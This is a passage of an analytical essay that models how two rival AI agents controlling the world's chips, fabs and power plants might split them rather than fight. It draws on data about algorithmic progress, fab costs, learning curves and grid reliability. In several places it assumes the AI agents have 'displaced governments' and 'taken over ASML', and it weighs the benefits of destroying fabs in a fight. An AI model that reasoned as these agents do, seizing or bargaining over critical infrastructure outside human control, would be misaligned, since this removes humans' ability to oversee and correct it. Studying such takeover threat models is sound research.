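The sixfold estimate is uncertain. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, halving compute would cause a delay of 7.6 months. In the forum discussion *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a participant considers costs falling 16- to 26-fold a year, which would reduce the delay to three months or less. The participant thinks these figures overstate how fast followers catch up. They would be even less suitable for two isolated agents, which could not copy methods a leader has already tested, as followers can.

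A delay of a few months may reduce the hardware's value only slightly if the agents expect to use it for decades. Suppose each agent runs half as many copies as a single owner would, and every improvement in those copies arrives 4.6 months late. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the delay reduces the value of an agent's half by at most about 4 per cent. A nine-month delay reduces it by at most about 8 per cent. Both losses are well below the 20 per cent that a fight destroys in the earlier examples.

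The previous section's estimates of 27 and 46 per cent were higher because they compared what models could do at the same moment. They are the better guide for an agent that cares mainly about the next year or two, while the lower figures are better for one that can wait and expects to get the same improvements eventually.

### Companies with a tenth of the compute

Some companies have had to manage with far less than half. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. For research compute alone, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion for 2025, MiniMax's at $142 million for nine months and Z.ai's at $183 million for six. At yearly rates, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai.

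Yet companies with far less compute have stayed within months of the leaders. Epoch AI, using an index of model ability, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. On the same index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026.

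*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag again on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Amazon rents large numbers of chips to Anthropic, so a shortage of hardware is unlikely to explain why Ergo was further behind.

Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. GPT-5, released by OpenAI less than six months earlier, took about 11 times as many, though that estimate is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, they would have become only about 2.3 times as efficient between the two releases, so most of the elevenfold difference must have another explanation, such as help from the leaders' work, wasteful training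 of GPT-5 or a mistake in the estimate.

Release dates may also make the lag look shorter than it is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds about two months to the American lead.

### How followers make up the difference

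Companies with less computing power can learn from those with more, for example through distillation, which here means training a model on another model's answers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect answers from Claude in over 16 million exchanges.

Epoch AI thinks that distillation can reduce the computing a company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. When researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into a model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 73 per cent on a mathematics test where the original scored 80. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29 per cent. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people exaggerate the effect, and that answers from leading models help a new model start to reason but are not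 the main source of Chinese progress.

Followers can also copy methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Staff who change companies take knowledge with them. But Epoch AI points out that leaders also learn from followers' publications and hire their researchers, so copying and staff moves narrow the gap less than they might seem to.

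A company can also buy or rent more chips, so its own hardware may understate the compute it uses. Chinese developers have rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai postponed releases after the United States tightened its rules on such rentals, and cites an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. This suggests that rented chips had been keeping the lag down.

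ChinaTalk reports that the think tank IFP tried to separate the effect of compute from that of distillation. IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them 13 months ahead. It also estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies close about half of that gap. A 16-fold difference is four halvings, so without distillation each halving would put a company a little over three months further behind.

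Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research on AI capabilities to 15 per cent of a company's computing. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example of a company's current allocation, such research uses 64 per cent, so the limit would amount to about two halvings.

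| Basis of the estimate | Difference in computing | Delay | Delay per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, sixfold yearly efficiency gain | 2 times | 4.6 months | 4.6 months |
| IFP, without distillation | 16 times | 13 months | 3.3 months |
| Observed Chinese lag, with copying | 16 times | 7 months | 1.8 months |
| Larsen and Dean, limit on research | about 4 times | 12 months | about 6 months |

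The lowest estimate of the delay is probably too low for two rival agents, because each could hide its new models from the other. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic now conceals Claude's full reasoning and says early evidence suggests this and other defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Agents that expected to be rivals for decades would have even more reason to hide their work. They also could not rent chips from anyone else. But if they agreed to share research, the delay could be shorter than any of these estimates.

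### Valuing a lead over the other agent

All of these delays measure how far an agent with half of the chips would be behind an owner with all of them. After an equal split, nobody has all of the chips, and neither agent is behind the other. If the agents mainly want to be ahead of each other, the lost output may matter little to them.

Governments and companies often treat AI this way. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

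Suppose each agent values its own output minus s times its rival's. It cares only about its own output if s is 0, and only about the difference between the two outputs if s is 1. If k is 1.5, an even split gives each agent an output of about 35 instead of the 50 it would have if nothing were lost. With s at 0.5, each agent counts that loss of 15 as only about 7, because its rival also loses 15.

At even odds, this does not change when an even split is better than fighting, because the damage from a fight also counts for less, by the same proportion. But an uneven split becomes much harder to accept, because when an agent gets less hardware, its rival gets more.

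If returns are constant, the odds are even and a fight destroys 20 per cent of the value, agents that care only about their own output would both accept any split between 40/60 and 60/40. With s at 0.5, the range narrows to about 47/53 to 53/47. With s at 1, both would accept only an equal split.

Increasing returns further narrow the range of splits that both agents would accept. With k at 1.2 and s at 0.5, neither agent would accept less than about 48.9 per cent of the hardware. A 52/48 split would then lead to a fight, although agents that didn't care about their relative position would have accepted it.

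A small advantage in hardware also puts an agent ahead in time. If both agents' algorithms improve sixfold a year, an agent with 55% of the hardware is about 1.3 months ahead of one with 45%. This lead would grow if better models made research faster, so an agent that feared being overtaken might object to even a slightly unequal split.

The agents would therefore need to measure the hardware precisely. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s, largely because outsiders cannot see how Google allocates its chips. To agree to within 1 or 2 per cent, the agents would have to inspect each other's data centres and agree on how much each type of chip is worth, which is hard because different types are difficult to compare.

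## Cost data on chip fabrication plants

Chips eventually fail and newer ones do more work, so two agents that divided the world's chips would still have to settle who makes the replacements. Chip plants are expensive, and few can produce the most advanced chips.

A fab turns wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 12 inches across, into chips. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Machines print a circuit pattern onto the wafer by lithography, which resembles developing a photograph, and repeat the pattern to make many copies of the chip. They then add more layers, test the chips and cut out the good ones. The yield is the proportion of chips that work.

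A leading-edge fab uses the most advanced process in volume production. Companies name these processes after ever smaller lengths, most recently 2 nanometres. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* counts only three companies that make leading-edge chips. LaPedus reports in *Foundryecosystem Report* that Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC were all increasing production of 2-nanometre chips in 2026.

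Larger producers can have lower costs for several reasons. They spread the cost of a building and its clean room, the dust-free hall that holds the machines, over more wafers, and the cost of research on the next process over more chips. They leave fewer machines partly idle. Their yields improve faster because they have more production to learn from. Agents could keep some of these savings even if they divided the plants, so the size of each saving matters.

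### What fabs cost and how big they are

Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new fab at around $20 billion. ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry* gives similar or higher figures for recent American projects. Intel originally expected to pay about $20 billion for each of two plants in Arizona, Samsung's site in Texas may cost $37 billion, and TSMC first planned to spend $65 billion on three plants in Phoenix. TSMC (2026) reports spending $40.9 billion on plants and equipment worldwide in 2025.

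However expensive chip plants are, if one half the size costs half as much, two owners can have one each and lose nothing. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that the capital needed to process 50,000 wafers a month has risen from about $16 billion for TSMC's 5-nanometre process to between $28 billion and $30 billion for its newest ones. This increase would affect large and small plants alike.

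Hutcheson (2010), in *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*, made a similar point about a prediction that fabs would soon cost $100 billion. Toshiba had just announced an $8.5 billion plant, but it was to process 240,000 wafers a month. Hutcheson argued that fab costs, measured by depreciation per wafer, had been flat for 20 years. Bajarin's figures suggest that these costs are no longer flat.

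McKinsey breaks down the lifetime cost of a plant that makes 400,000 wafers a year with an older, 28-nanometre process. Machines account for about 35 per cent, materials for 25 per cent, and construction and utilities for 10 to 15 per cent each. Owners buy materials, and to a large extent machines, in proportion to output, so most of the cost should divide fairly well.

The world also has enough fabs for agents to divide them without splitting any single plant. OECD's *The chip landscape* lists 48 that can make advanced logic chips, which do calculations and have features below 20 nanometres. These fabs have an average capacity equivalent to about 32,000 12-inch wafers a month. But only some of the 48 can make the newest chips, so two agents with 24 plants each might still have very unequal shares.

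### Machines come in whole units

Dividing a single production line is harder, because nobody can buy half a machine. Suppose a line processes 50,000 wafers a month and uses three types of machine.

| Machine | Wafers a month per machine | Needed for one line of 50,000 | Needed for two lines of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2,500 | 20 | 20 |
| Type B | 60,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Type C | 20,000 | 3 | 4 |
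| Total | | 24 | 26 |

The two smaller lines need 26 machines instead of 24, or about 8 per cent more. The extra cost depends on which machines the owners have to duplicate. If one type B machine costs as much as ten of the others, equipping the two smaller lines costs a third more than equipping the single larger one.

Larger lines lose less this way. A line for 100,000 wafers needs 47 machines, and two lines for 50,000 each need 48 in total, only 2 per cent more.

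These figures are for new lines. If two agents split the original 24 machines, only one can have the type B machine, and the other makes nothing until it gets its own. Even then, the two together could process only 45,000 wafers a month, 10 per cent fewer than before the split, because one agent would have two type C machines and the other only one.

Fab owners try to choose plant sizes that leave few machines idle. The Memory Guy's *Why are NAND Flash Fabs so Huge?* gives a toy example with machines that handle three, two and seven wafers an hour. All the machines are fully used only if the plant processes 42 wafers an hour or a multiple of that. Real fabs are harder to balance because wafers return to the same machines many times and machines break down.

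### Cost per wafer at different sizes

The Memory Guy also reports results from a cost model of flash memory plants by Scotten Jones of the consultancy IC Knowledge. The cost per wafer is 50 per cent higher at a plant that processes 8,000 wafers a month than at one that processes a million. It is 5 per cent higher at 70,000 a month and 1 per cent higher at 250,000.

These three figures closely fit a simple rule in which each plant has a fixed cost equal to the cost of processing about 4,000 wafers a month, and all other costs rise in proportion to output. Splitting the same budget between two plants means paying the fixed cost twice, so together they process about 4,000 fewer wafers a month in total than one plant would.

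| Wafers a month, one plant | Wafers a month, two plants for the same money | Partition loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 16,000 | 20% |
| 50,000 | 46,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 96,000 | 4% |
| 250,000 | 246,000 | 2% |

If a fight at even odds would destroy 20 per cent of the value, the agents would be better off having two plants than fighting, unless their total budget was too small for a plant of 20,000 wafers a month. A budget large enough for a plant of 50,000 wafers a month corresponds to a scale exponent of only about 1.12.

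The minimum efficient scale for flash memory would be around 70,000 wafers a month, if a cost within 5 per cent of the lowest counts as efficient. The Memory Guy says that 60,000 is efficient for DRAM, the working memory in computers, because it needs a different mix of machines. The average advanced logic fab is only about half that size, so the figure may be different for logic chips too. The smaller size suggests either that logic plants reach low costs at a smaller scale or that neighbouring plants share some of their fixed costs.

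The OECD says fabs for advanced logic and memory are growing to benefit from economies of scale. But *Megafabs* (2008), from the industry newsletter The Chip Insider, argued that simple economies of scale did not explain why companies built plants for 80,000 wafers a month or more. It called the reasons "mostly managerial". A company with fewer plants needs fewer managers, has fewer internal disputes and goes to its bankers less often.

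AI agents might not care about any of that, but some of the newsletter's other reasons would still apply. Most fabs become less efficient when they use more than 93 per cent of their capacity, so a plant for 100,000 wafers has about 7,000 to spare for urgent orders or breakdowns. Two plants half that size have about 3,500 each, and rivals might refuse to lend each other capacity. Engineers at a large plant also find yield problems sooner, and they can apply a solution throughout the plant without persuading another plant's staff to accept it.

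### Learning from production

Chip yields start low and improve with practice. Irwin and Klenow (1994) note in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that as many as 90 per cent of chips may be faulty early in a product's life, and fewer than 10 per cent later. Economists measure this learning by how much a chip's cost falls each time cumulative output doubles.

Irwin and Klenow studied 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on the firms' costs, so they used a model of competition to infer them from prices and market shares. Costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, and a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. Experience carried over only weakly from one generation to the next.

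Goldberg and colleagues did a similar analysis for foundries, which make chips that other companies design. They used 17,089 survey responses about orders placed between 2004 and 2019. Their main estimate is that costs fall by 22 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16 to 28 per cent. A foundry learned roughly seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount made in another country.

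The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about learning, and falls to 4.5 per cent if the model rules out learning between foundries and between products. Chinese foundries entered the market with lower prices than the Taiwanese and Japanese leaders, and their prices then fell more slowly. In the main model, the team treats this as a sign that the Chinese foundries had already learned from the leaders. It controls for wage differences and constant subsidies, but cannot rule out temporary subsidies to new plants.

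These learning rates give rough estimates of partition losses. If two agents each make half of the chips with a new process and learn nothing from each other, each always has half the experience a single owner would have, so the partition loss equals the learning rate. If some learning passes between them, the loss is smaller.

| Source of the learning rate | No learning from the other agent | Some learning, as estimated | All experience shared |
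|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| Goldberg and colleagues, main estimate | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The loss is smaller for processes already in use, because both agents can start with everything learned at the plants before the split. Suppose they divide the plants after four years of steady production and each makes half of the chips for another four years. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the loss grows from zero to about 9 per cent by the end of the second four years.

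Parties may find it difficult to share everything they learn, even if they want to. Irwin and Klenow could not test whether experience transfers between plants, and the accounts they cite disagree. IBM engineers wrote that their plants in Germany and Vermont exchanged every improvement in yield almost immediately. A study of Japanese firms found that knowledge transferred only partly, because yields often depended on conditions in a particular plant. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* likewise finds that some knowledge is lost when a process moves to a new plant.

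That last paper also attributes learning to deliberate work on yields, not just to production volume. AI agents could therefore share the results of that work without running a plant together. If they had run the plants themselves and kept complete records, they would be better placed to do this than human engineers, whose skills are partly unwritten. But records can't replace missing machines, and settings that work in one plant may need adjusting in another.

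### Building plants elsewhere

TSMC's overseas fabs, far from its main sites in Taiwan, give some evidence of what separate plants cost. The company says they reduced its gross margin in 2025, although the margin still rose to 59.9 per cent. DIGITIMES reports that TSMC expects the overseas fabs to lower the margin by 2 to 3 per cent at first and by 3 to 4 per cent later. Those figures are averages for the whole company, including its cheaper plants in Taiwan, so the extra cost at the overseas sites must be much larger.

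Much of that cost depends on location. McKinsey compares plants of the same size and finds that construction, excluding equipment, costs at least twice as much in the United States and Europe as in Taiwan. Labour accounts for less than 10 per cent of costs in Taiwan but makes up about half of the cost gap between Taiwan and the United States. Machines and materials cost roughly the same everywhere.

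McKinsey's model puts the cost of a wafer made in Germany at about $4,000, or about $3,000 after a subsidy, which is close to the cost in Taiwan. Without the subsidy, German wafers cost about a third more than Taiwanese ones, even though the German plant is no smaller. An agent that received plants in expensive places would want compensation, but the loss would come from the plants' locations, not from having two owners. TSMC's overseas plants show that distant plants can use the same process profitably. But they rely on processes developed by the company's central research teams, so they don't show what a fully independent producer would pay.

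Terafab, a fab that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas, is closer to an independent producer. *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) puts the first phase at more than $16.8 billion. The consultancy Strategic Partnerships reports that earlier plans called for $55 billion initially and $119 billion in total.

Terafab's target is a million wafers a month after 2032, about 300,000 of them for logic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. At Bajarin's prices, the logic capacity alone would cost about $170 billion to $180 billion, more than the projected cost of the whole plan. In another issue, LaPedus quotes a TD Cowen analyst who estimates that $55 billion might buy capacity for 50,000 logic wafers and 100,000 DRAM wafers a month.

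The project also shows how hard it is to start without know-how. SpaceX and Tesla have no experience of making chips, and Terafab is working with Intel to adopt Intel's processes instead of developing its own. Terafab has not yet named a partner for memory, which would use 70 per cent of its wafers. Two AI agents that each had a full copy of an existing process would start with know-how that Terafab has not been able to get with money alone.

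Terafab's owners plan to build it in phases, and the project has eight separate tax agreements. TSMC's site in Phoenix also has several fabs. Two agents could divide such a site by taking different phases or buildings, if each had its own complete set of machines. The two parts might still share power lines and supplies of water and gas, so either agent could interfere with the other's production. But duplicating those connections should cost much less than duplicating the plants.

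### Paying for the next process

An agent that inherits a finished fab can keep making the same chips for years. TSMC still sells chips from its 7-nanometre family, which is several generations behind its newest. McKinsey notes that older plants can become cheaper to run than new ones, because their yields have improved and their owners have already written off much of the equipment. Two agents with a working plant each would therefore lose little from the split at first.

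The loss from dividing the plants would come when the agents needed a new process. TSMC spent 6.5 per cent of its revenue, or about $8 billion, on research and development in 2025. Its operating profit was 50.8 per cent of revenue, so research made up about 13 per cent of its costs. If two agents each had half of TSMC's plants and each did all of this research, together they would produce about 15 per cent fewer wafers for the same money.

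That figure is probably too high for agents that control every fab. They could spread the research over more plants than TSMC has. They might also need fewer kinds of chip than TSMC, which used 305 distinct technologies to make products for 534 customers in 2025. But research may become more expensive as features approach the size of atoms.

Chipmakers already duplicate much of this work, since Intel, Samsung and TSMC each develop their own processes. If two agents continued only two of these programmes, they would duplicate less work than the industry does now. The 15 per cent loss is relative to a single owner running one programme, not to the present industry.

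New processes also need new machines. Bajarin estimates that companies reused 60 to 70 per cent of their equipment in the last major change of process, but that the proportion is falling sharply because the newest transistors need different tools. An agent that inherited a modern fab could therefore find much of its equipment unsuitable for the next process. Keeping up would be expensive, but most of the spending would rise with the size of the plant, so it would not greatly favour a single owner.

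ICLE stresses that chipmakers have to commit tens of billions of dollars years before they know what customers will want. Agents that use their own chips might avoid this risk, because they would know much more about future demand. They could also develop a process together and then build separate plants, much as rival chipmakers have done in joint ventures. TSMC already separates the two activities, with central teams developing new logic processes and individual fabs improving the ones they use.

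### One supplier of lithography machines

Some equipment is much harder to duplicate than the fabs. Chips at 5 nanometres and below require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print fine patterns. LaPedus reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. The current type costs about $180 million, and a newer type that prints finer details costs about $400 million.

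Two agents could divide the existing EUV machines by number, although a small fab might need a whole machine even if it used only part of its capacity. They could not divide ASML this way, because it is the only company that makes new ones, and it relies on specialists such as Zeiss, which makes its mirrors. An agent without access to ASML and its suppliers could keep its existing machines running only as long as it could repair them.

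Export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying EUV machines. LaPedus describes SMIC, China's largest foundry, as stuck at 7 nanometres, with a 5-nanometre process still in development. China has money, engineers and a large chip industry, but has not been able to make up for the missing machines.

AI agents that had taken over ASML would be in a better position than China because each could copy ASML's designs and software. They would still need to build the factories that make its lasers, mirrors and other parts, and learn to run them. It is unclear how long this would take. China's difficulties suggest it would be slow, but China had to work without the designs.

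Losing access to ASML might also take years to have its full effect. TSMC plans to use the current type of EUV machine for every process up to the one it expects to introduce in 2029, so an agent with enough of these machines could follow the same path for a while without buying the newer type. But it would need more machines to expand, and it would increasingly need replacements as the existing ones wore out.

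The agents could most simply avoid the loss by keeping ASML whole and sharing the machines it makes, but this brings back the custody problem. The agent without custody could protect itself by controlling one of ASML's essential suppliers. The indivisibility is therefore mainly in the supply of machines rather than in the fabs that use them.

### How much a fight would destroy

The comparison also depends on how much a fight would damage the fabs. They are easy to disrupt because wafers go through hundreds of precisely controlled steps in an extremely clean environment. In the example with 24 machines, destroying the single type B machine would stop the whole line. Two lines with a type B machine each would lose only half their combined output if one of those machines were destroyed. Dividing a plant can therefore make production more expensive but harder to stop.

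Concentration increases the danger. The Chip Insider warned in 2008 that a natural disaster or pandemic could cut off 60 to 80 per cent of the chips that foundries supply to companies without their own fabs. A war might do the same. An attacker that wanted to use the fabs afterwards would have a reason to spare them, though a losing agent might want to destroy them.

Replacing a large fab takes well over a year. Semiconductor Digest describes plants with about 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 connections to gases, power and other supplies. One such plant in Taiwan took about 20 months to build. In the United States, the process takes about 38 months from permits and design to the first wafers. Tom's Hardware says leading-edge plants usually need three years or more from planning to volume production.

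With the yearly discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a fight that stopped all production for 20 months would destroy about 16 per cent of the value of the fabs' present and future output, and a 38-month stoppage would destroy about 28 per cent. Neither figure includes the cost of rebuilding, and chips already in data centres could keep working during the stoppage.

Replacing many fabs at once would take longer. The OECD's figures imply that Taiwan can process about 690,000 12-inch wafers a month for advanced logic chips. At Bajarin's prices, rebuilding that capacity would cost roughly $220 billion to $410 billion, or five to ten times what TSMC spent on plants and equipment in 2025. The cost would be somewhat lower in practice because some of these plants make older chips with cheaper machines. If production recovered steadily over five years, the loss would be about 22 per cent of the output's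 value. If it took ten years, the loss would be about 38 per cent.

Losses this large would make almost any of the splits described above better than fighting at even odds. But the result depends on how patient the agents are. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, losing all production for 38 months removes only about 3 per cent of the total value, because the agents care nearly as much about output decades later. A permanent partition loss of 4 per cent, such as the loss from making 100,000 wafers a month in two plants instead of one, would then be worse than the interruption. Very patient agents might therefore prefer to fight over fabs unless rebuilding was expensive or the fight caused lasting damage elsewhere.

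Destroying ASML or its main suppliers could cause that kind of damage. The construction times above assume that a builder can buy the machines it needs. If the winner first had to rebuild the factories that make lithography machines, it might finish its fab buildings long before it had any of those machines to install.

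## Cost and reliability data on electricity supply

Two agents that divided the world's data centres and fabs would also need to divide the electricity that runs them. This could waste value in three ways. Each agent might need smaller power stations, which cost more per unit of power. Each would have fewer stations to cover for one that failed. And each might have too little power to run a single very large data centre.

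Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI computing's worldwide power use at tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses. A large coal or nuclear unit supplies roughly one gigawatt, so each agent could take many whole stations.

### The size of a power station

Engineers often estimate the cost of a larger machine with a simple rule:

cost = b × capacity^n

Here b is a constant and n is often about 0.6. *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics* (Phung, 1987) explains the rule by geometry. A boiler's cost depends roughly on its surface area, but its capacity depends on its volume. Doubling the volume increases the surface area by only 59 per cent.

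Suppose a power station's cost rises as its capacity to the power n. If n is 0.6, two half-size stations cost 32 per cent more than one full-size station. The capacity a budget can buy rises as the budget to the power 1/n, so the scale exponent k is 1/n, or about 1.67.

| n | Extra cost of two half-size stations | Partition loss for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 37% |
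| 0.8 | 15% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 7% |

Most of the engineering studies that Phung reviewed estimated n at 0.7 to 0.9 for coal plants and 0.4 to 0.6 for nuclear plants, for sizes between 400 and 1,000 megawatts. Statistical studies of actual plant costs usually found much weaker economies of scale, and one found none among 116 coal units completed between 1972 and 1977. Phung attributes this to regulation and long construction times, which added interest and other costs that did not fall with size. In one of Phung's illustrations, increasing the financial share of a plant's cost from 15 to 50 per cent raises n from 0.55 to 0.76. Agents that had displaced governments would have no regulators to satisfy, so the engineering estimates may describe their costs better, but they would still lose output while waiting for a large plant to be built.

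Construction also accounts for only part of the cost of electricity, about 40 per cent for coal and 60 per cent for nuclear in Phung's figures. If the other costs rise in proportion to output, replacing one coal plant with two half-size ones makes electricity about 6 per cent more expensive when n is 0.8. For nuclear power, with n at 0.5, the increase is about 25 per cent.

These losses arise only if an agent needs less power than one efficient station supplies. The best-known estimate of where economies of scale end in US generation comes from a 1976 study by Christensen and Greene. Huettner and Landon (1978) report in *Electric Utilities* that the study found constant returns for companies producing as little as 19.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which takes about 3,800 megawatts of capacity. According to Phung, the study found significant economies of scale at nearly all companies in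 1955, but by 1970 most US electricity came from companies too large to gain by growing.

Huettner and Landon object that the study covered only generation, about half of a utility's costs, and treated groups of affiliated companies as single firms, which would make the threshold look too high. They analysed 74 utilities in 1971 and found that production costs per kilowatt-hour fell with size and then rose. Their coefficients imply that costs were lowest at roughly 1,400 to 1,900 megawatts. In *Returns to scale in electricity generation*, Bernstein and Parmeter (2019) repeated two influential studies with newer data and found that returns to scale declined between 1955 and 1996.

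Even if AI's power supply were only 20 gigawatts, two agents with equal shares would each have 10 gigawatts, more than twice the 3,800-megawatt threshold. Both could therefore generate at an efficient scale.

Newer generation often comes in smaller units. Solar farms and batteries consist of many identical modules, so half a farm costs roughly half as much, apart from shared items such as the grid connection. Gas turbines are larger than these modules but much smaller than most reactors. For the boilers, turbines and generators of steam plants, Thunder Said Energy, a consultancy, finds that a tenfold increase in size cuts the cost per unit of capacity by 20 to 40 per cent. This gives an n of about 0.78 to 0.90, close to Phung's range for coal.

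The same figures imply that steam equipment a tenth of the size costs 25 to 67 per cent more per unit of capacity, which is why Thunder Said Energy questions whether small reactors will make nuclear power cheaper. Makers of small reactors hope that repeated factory production will offset this disadvantage. If it doesn't, agents could still share out the existing large reactors.

Agents dividing up power plants would have to compare more than nominal capacity. PJM (2025), which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, rates each kind of plant by how much it helps when power is short. In its ratings for 2027/28, 100 megawatts of nuclear capacity counts as 95 megawatts, gas turbines as 61, four-hour batteries as 58 and solar panels that follow the sun as only 8. Most of the risk of shortage in PJM's area comes on winter days, so the ratings would be different in a sunnier place.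 But an agent that accepted solar farms in exchange for the same nominal capacity in reactors could end up with far less power when supply is short.

### Stations joined in one grid

Connecting many power stations has a separate benefit, even when each is large enough to be efficient, because they rarely all fail together. Suppose a grid has 20 equal stations, each out of service 10 per cent of the time, and demand equals the output of 16. The grid has a shortage when five or more stations are out at once. If two agents each take ten stations and half the demand, each agent has a shortage when three or more of its own stations are out.

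| Arrangement | Chance of a shortage | Share of total demand unmet |
|---|---|---|
| One grid of 20 stations, demand 16 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Two grids of 10, demand 8 each | 7.0% in each | 1.1% |
| Two grids of 11, demand 8 each | 1.9% in each | 0.3% |

Splitting the grid makes shortages more frequent, but most equal the output of a single station. So the split deprives users of only about 0.7 per cent of the electricity they want. Adding one station to each half, or 10 per cent more capacity, more than makes up for the loss.

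Larger grids need proportionally less spare capacity. If a grid has 100 stations and demand equals the output of 80, splitting it into two equal halves raises the chance of a shortage from 0.08 per cent for the whole grid to 0.94 per cent in each half. Adding three stations to each half, a 6 per cent increase in capacity, reduces that chance to 0.05 per cent.

Grid operators plan for a reserve margin, which is capacity beyond expected peak demand. They commonly make it large enough to limit shortages to about one day in ten years. PJM's margin for 2027/28 is 20 per cent, and it would be 21.5 per cent if PJM could not count on emergency help from its neighbours. PJM has used the same 1.5-point allowance for this help for several years instead of recalculating it.

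Other regions rely on their neighbours more. Brooks, Silverstein and Gramlich (2025), in *Resource Adequacy Value of Interregional Transmission*, estimate that such help lowers the necessary margin by 3.5 points for MISO, the operator of a large central US grid, 7 points for New England and 8 points for the Tennessee Valley Authority. Supporters of new transmission lines paid for the report, but its figures come mostly from the operators' planning. Judging by these figures, a region cut off from its neighbours would need a few per cent more capacity, and small regions would usually need the most.

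All the calculations with equal stations assume that failures are independent, but real failures often aren't. PJM's model uses records from seven very cold days since 2012. At seven in the morning on those days, between 3 and 24 per cent of conventional capacity was out of service, not counting planned maintenance. If hundreds of plants had failed independently, the proportion would have varied much less.

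Suppose severe cold raised every station's chance of failure to 25 per cent in the example with 20 stations. The joined grid would then be short 59 per cent of the time, and each half on its own 47 per cent. Joining the halves would no longer make a shortage less likely, because on average five stations would be out and the reserve is only four. Each half could still use any surplus from the other, but there would seldom be much.

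Links between distant regions help more because bad weather seldom affects them all equally. During a severe storm in December 2022, some US regions had spare power while their neighbours were short. Even so, Brooks and colleagues calculate that MISO can count on only 4,351 of the 12,000 megawatts it might import without a firm contract. An agent could also protect itself by storing fuel. PJM rates gas turbines that can burn a second fuel at 77 per cent of their capacity, compared with 61 per cent for those that can't.

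Connected grids also let cheap power stations in one place replace expensive ones elsewhere. *EU market integration & South East Europe* (Fransen, 2026), a presentation from the EU energy regulators' agency, cites an estimate that cross-border electricity trade was worth about €32 billion in 2025, compared with isolated national markets. The NEMO Committee's *CACM Annual Report 2025* puts the volume traded in the European day-ahead market at 1,900 terawatt-hours, so the benefit was about €17 per megawatt-hour traded.

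That figure probably overstates the loss from a division between two agents. It compares trade with no trade between dozens of markets, whereas two agents could each keep a large connected area. It also assumes the existing power stations stay the same, although isolated regions would gradually build a different mix. The estimate is also sensitive to prices and method. Newbery, Strbac and Viehoff (2015), in *The benefits of integrating European electricity markets*, estimated that using the existing links better could add up to €3.3 billion a year, more than all the gains from trade at the time.

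### Power for one very large site

A grid may have enough electricity in total and still be unable to deliver 10 gigawatts to one data centre. Epoch AI's design for a training run avoids this problem by splitting the run across 23 linked sites. To place the sites, it looked for gas plants that stood idle for much of the year. The chosen plants each had between 307 and 779 megawatts of spare capacity, or about 10 gigawatts altogether. Rock Springs in Maryland, which had the most, produced 2 per cent of what it could have generated in a year.

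Epoch AI also cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres if they reduced their use for about 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. Agents could pause a training run for those hours with little loss, whereas stopping a fab might ruin the wafers in process.

The spare capacity is much less useful to a data centre that can't pause, because plants that stand idle most of the year may be essential on the coldest or hottest days. Many of Epoch AI's 23 plants are in PJM's area. PA Environment Daily (2026) reports that PJM's auction for 2027/28 fell 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. According to Synapse Energy Economics' *The Next Decade in PJM*, PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres causing 94 per cent of the growth.

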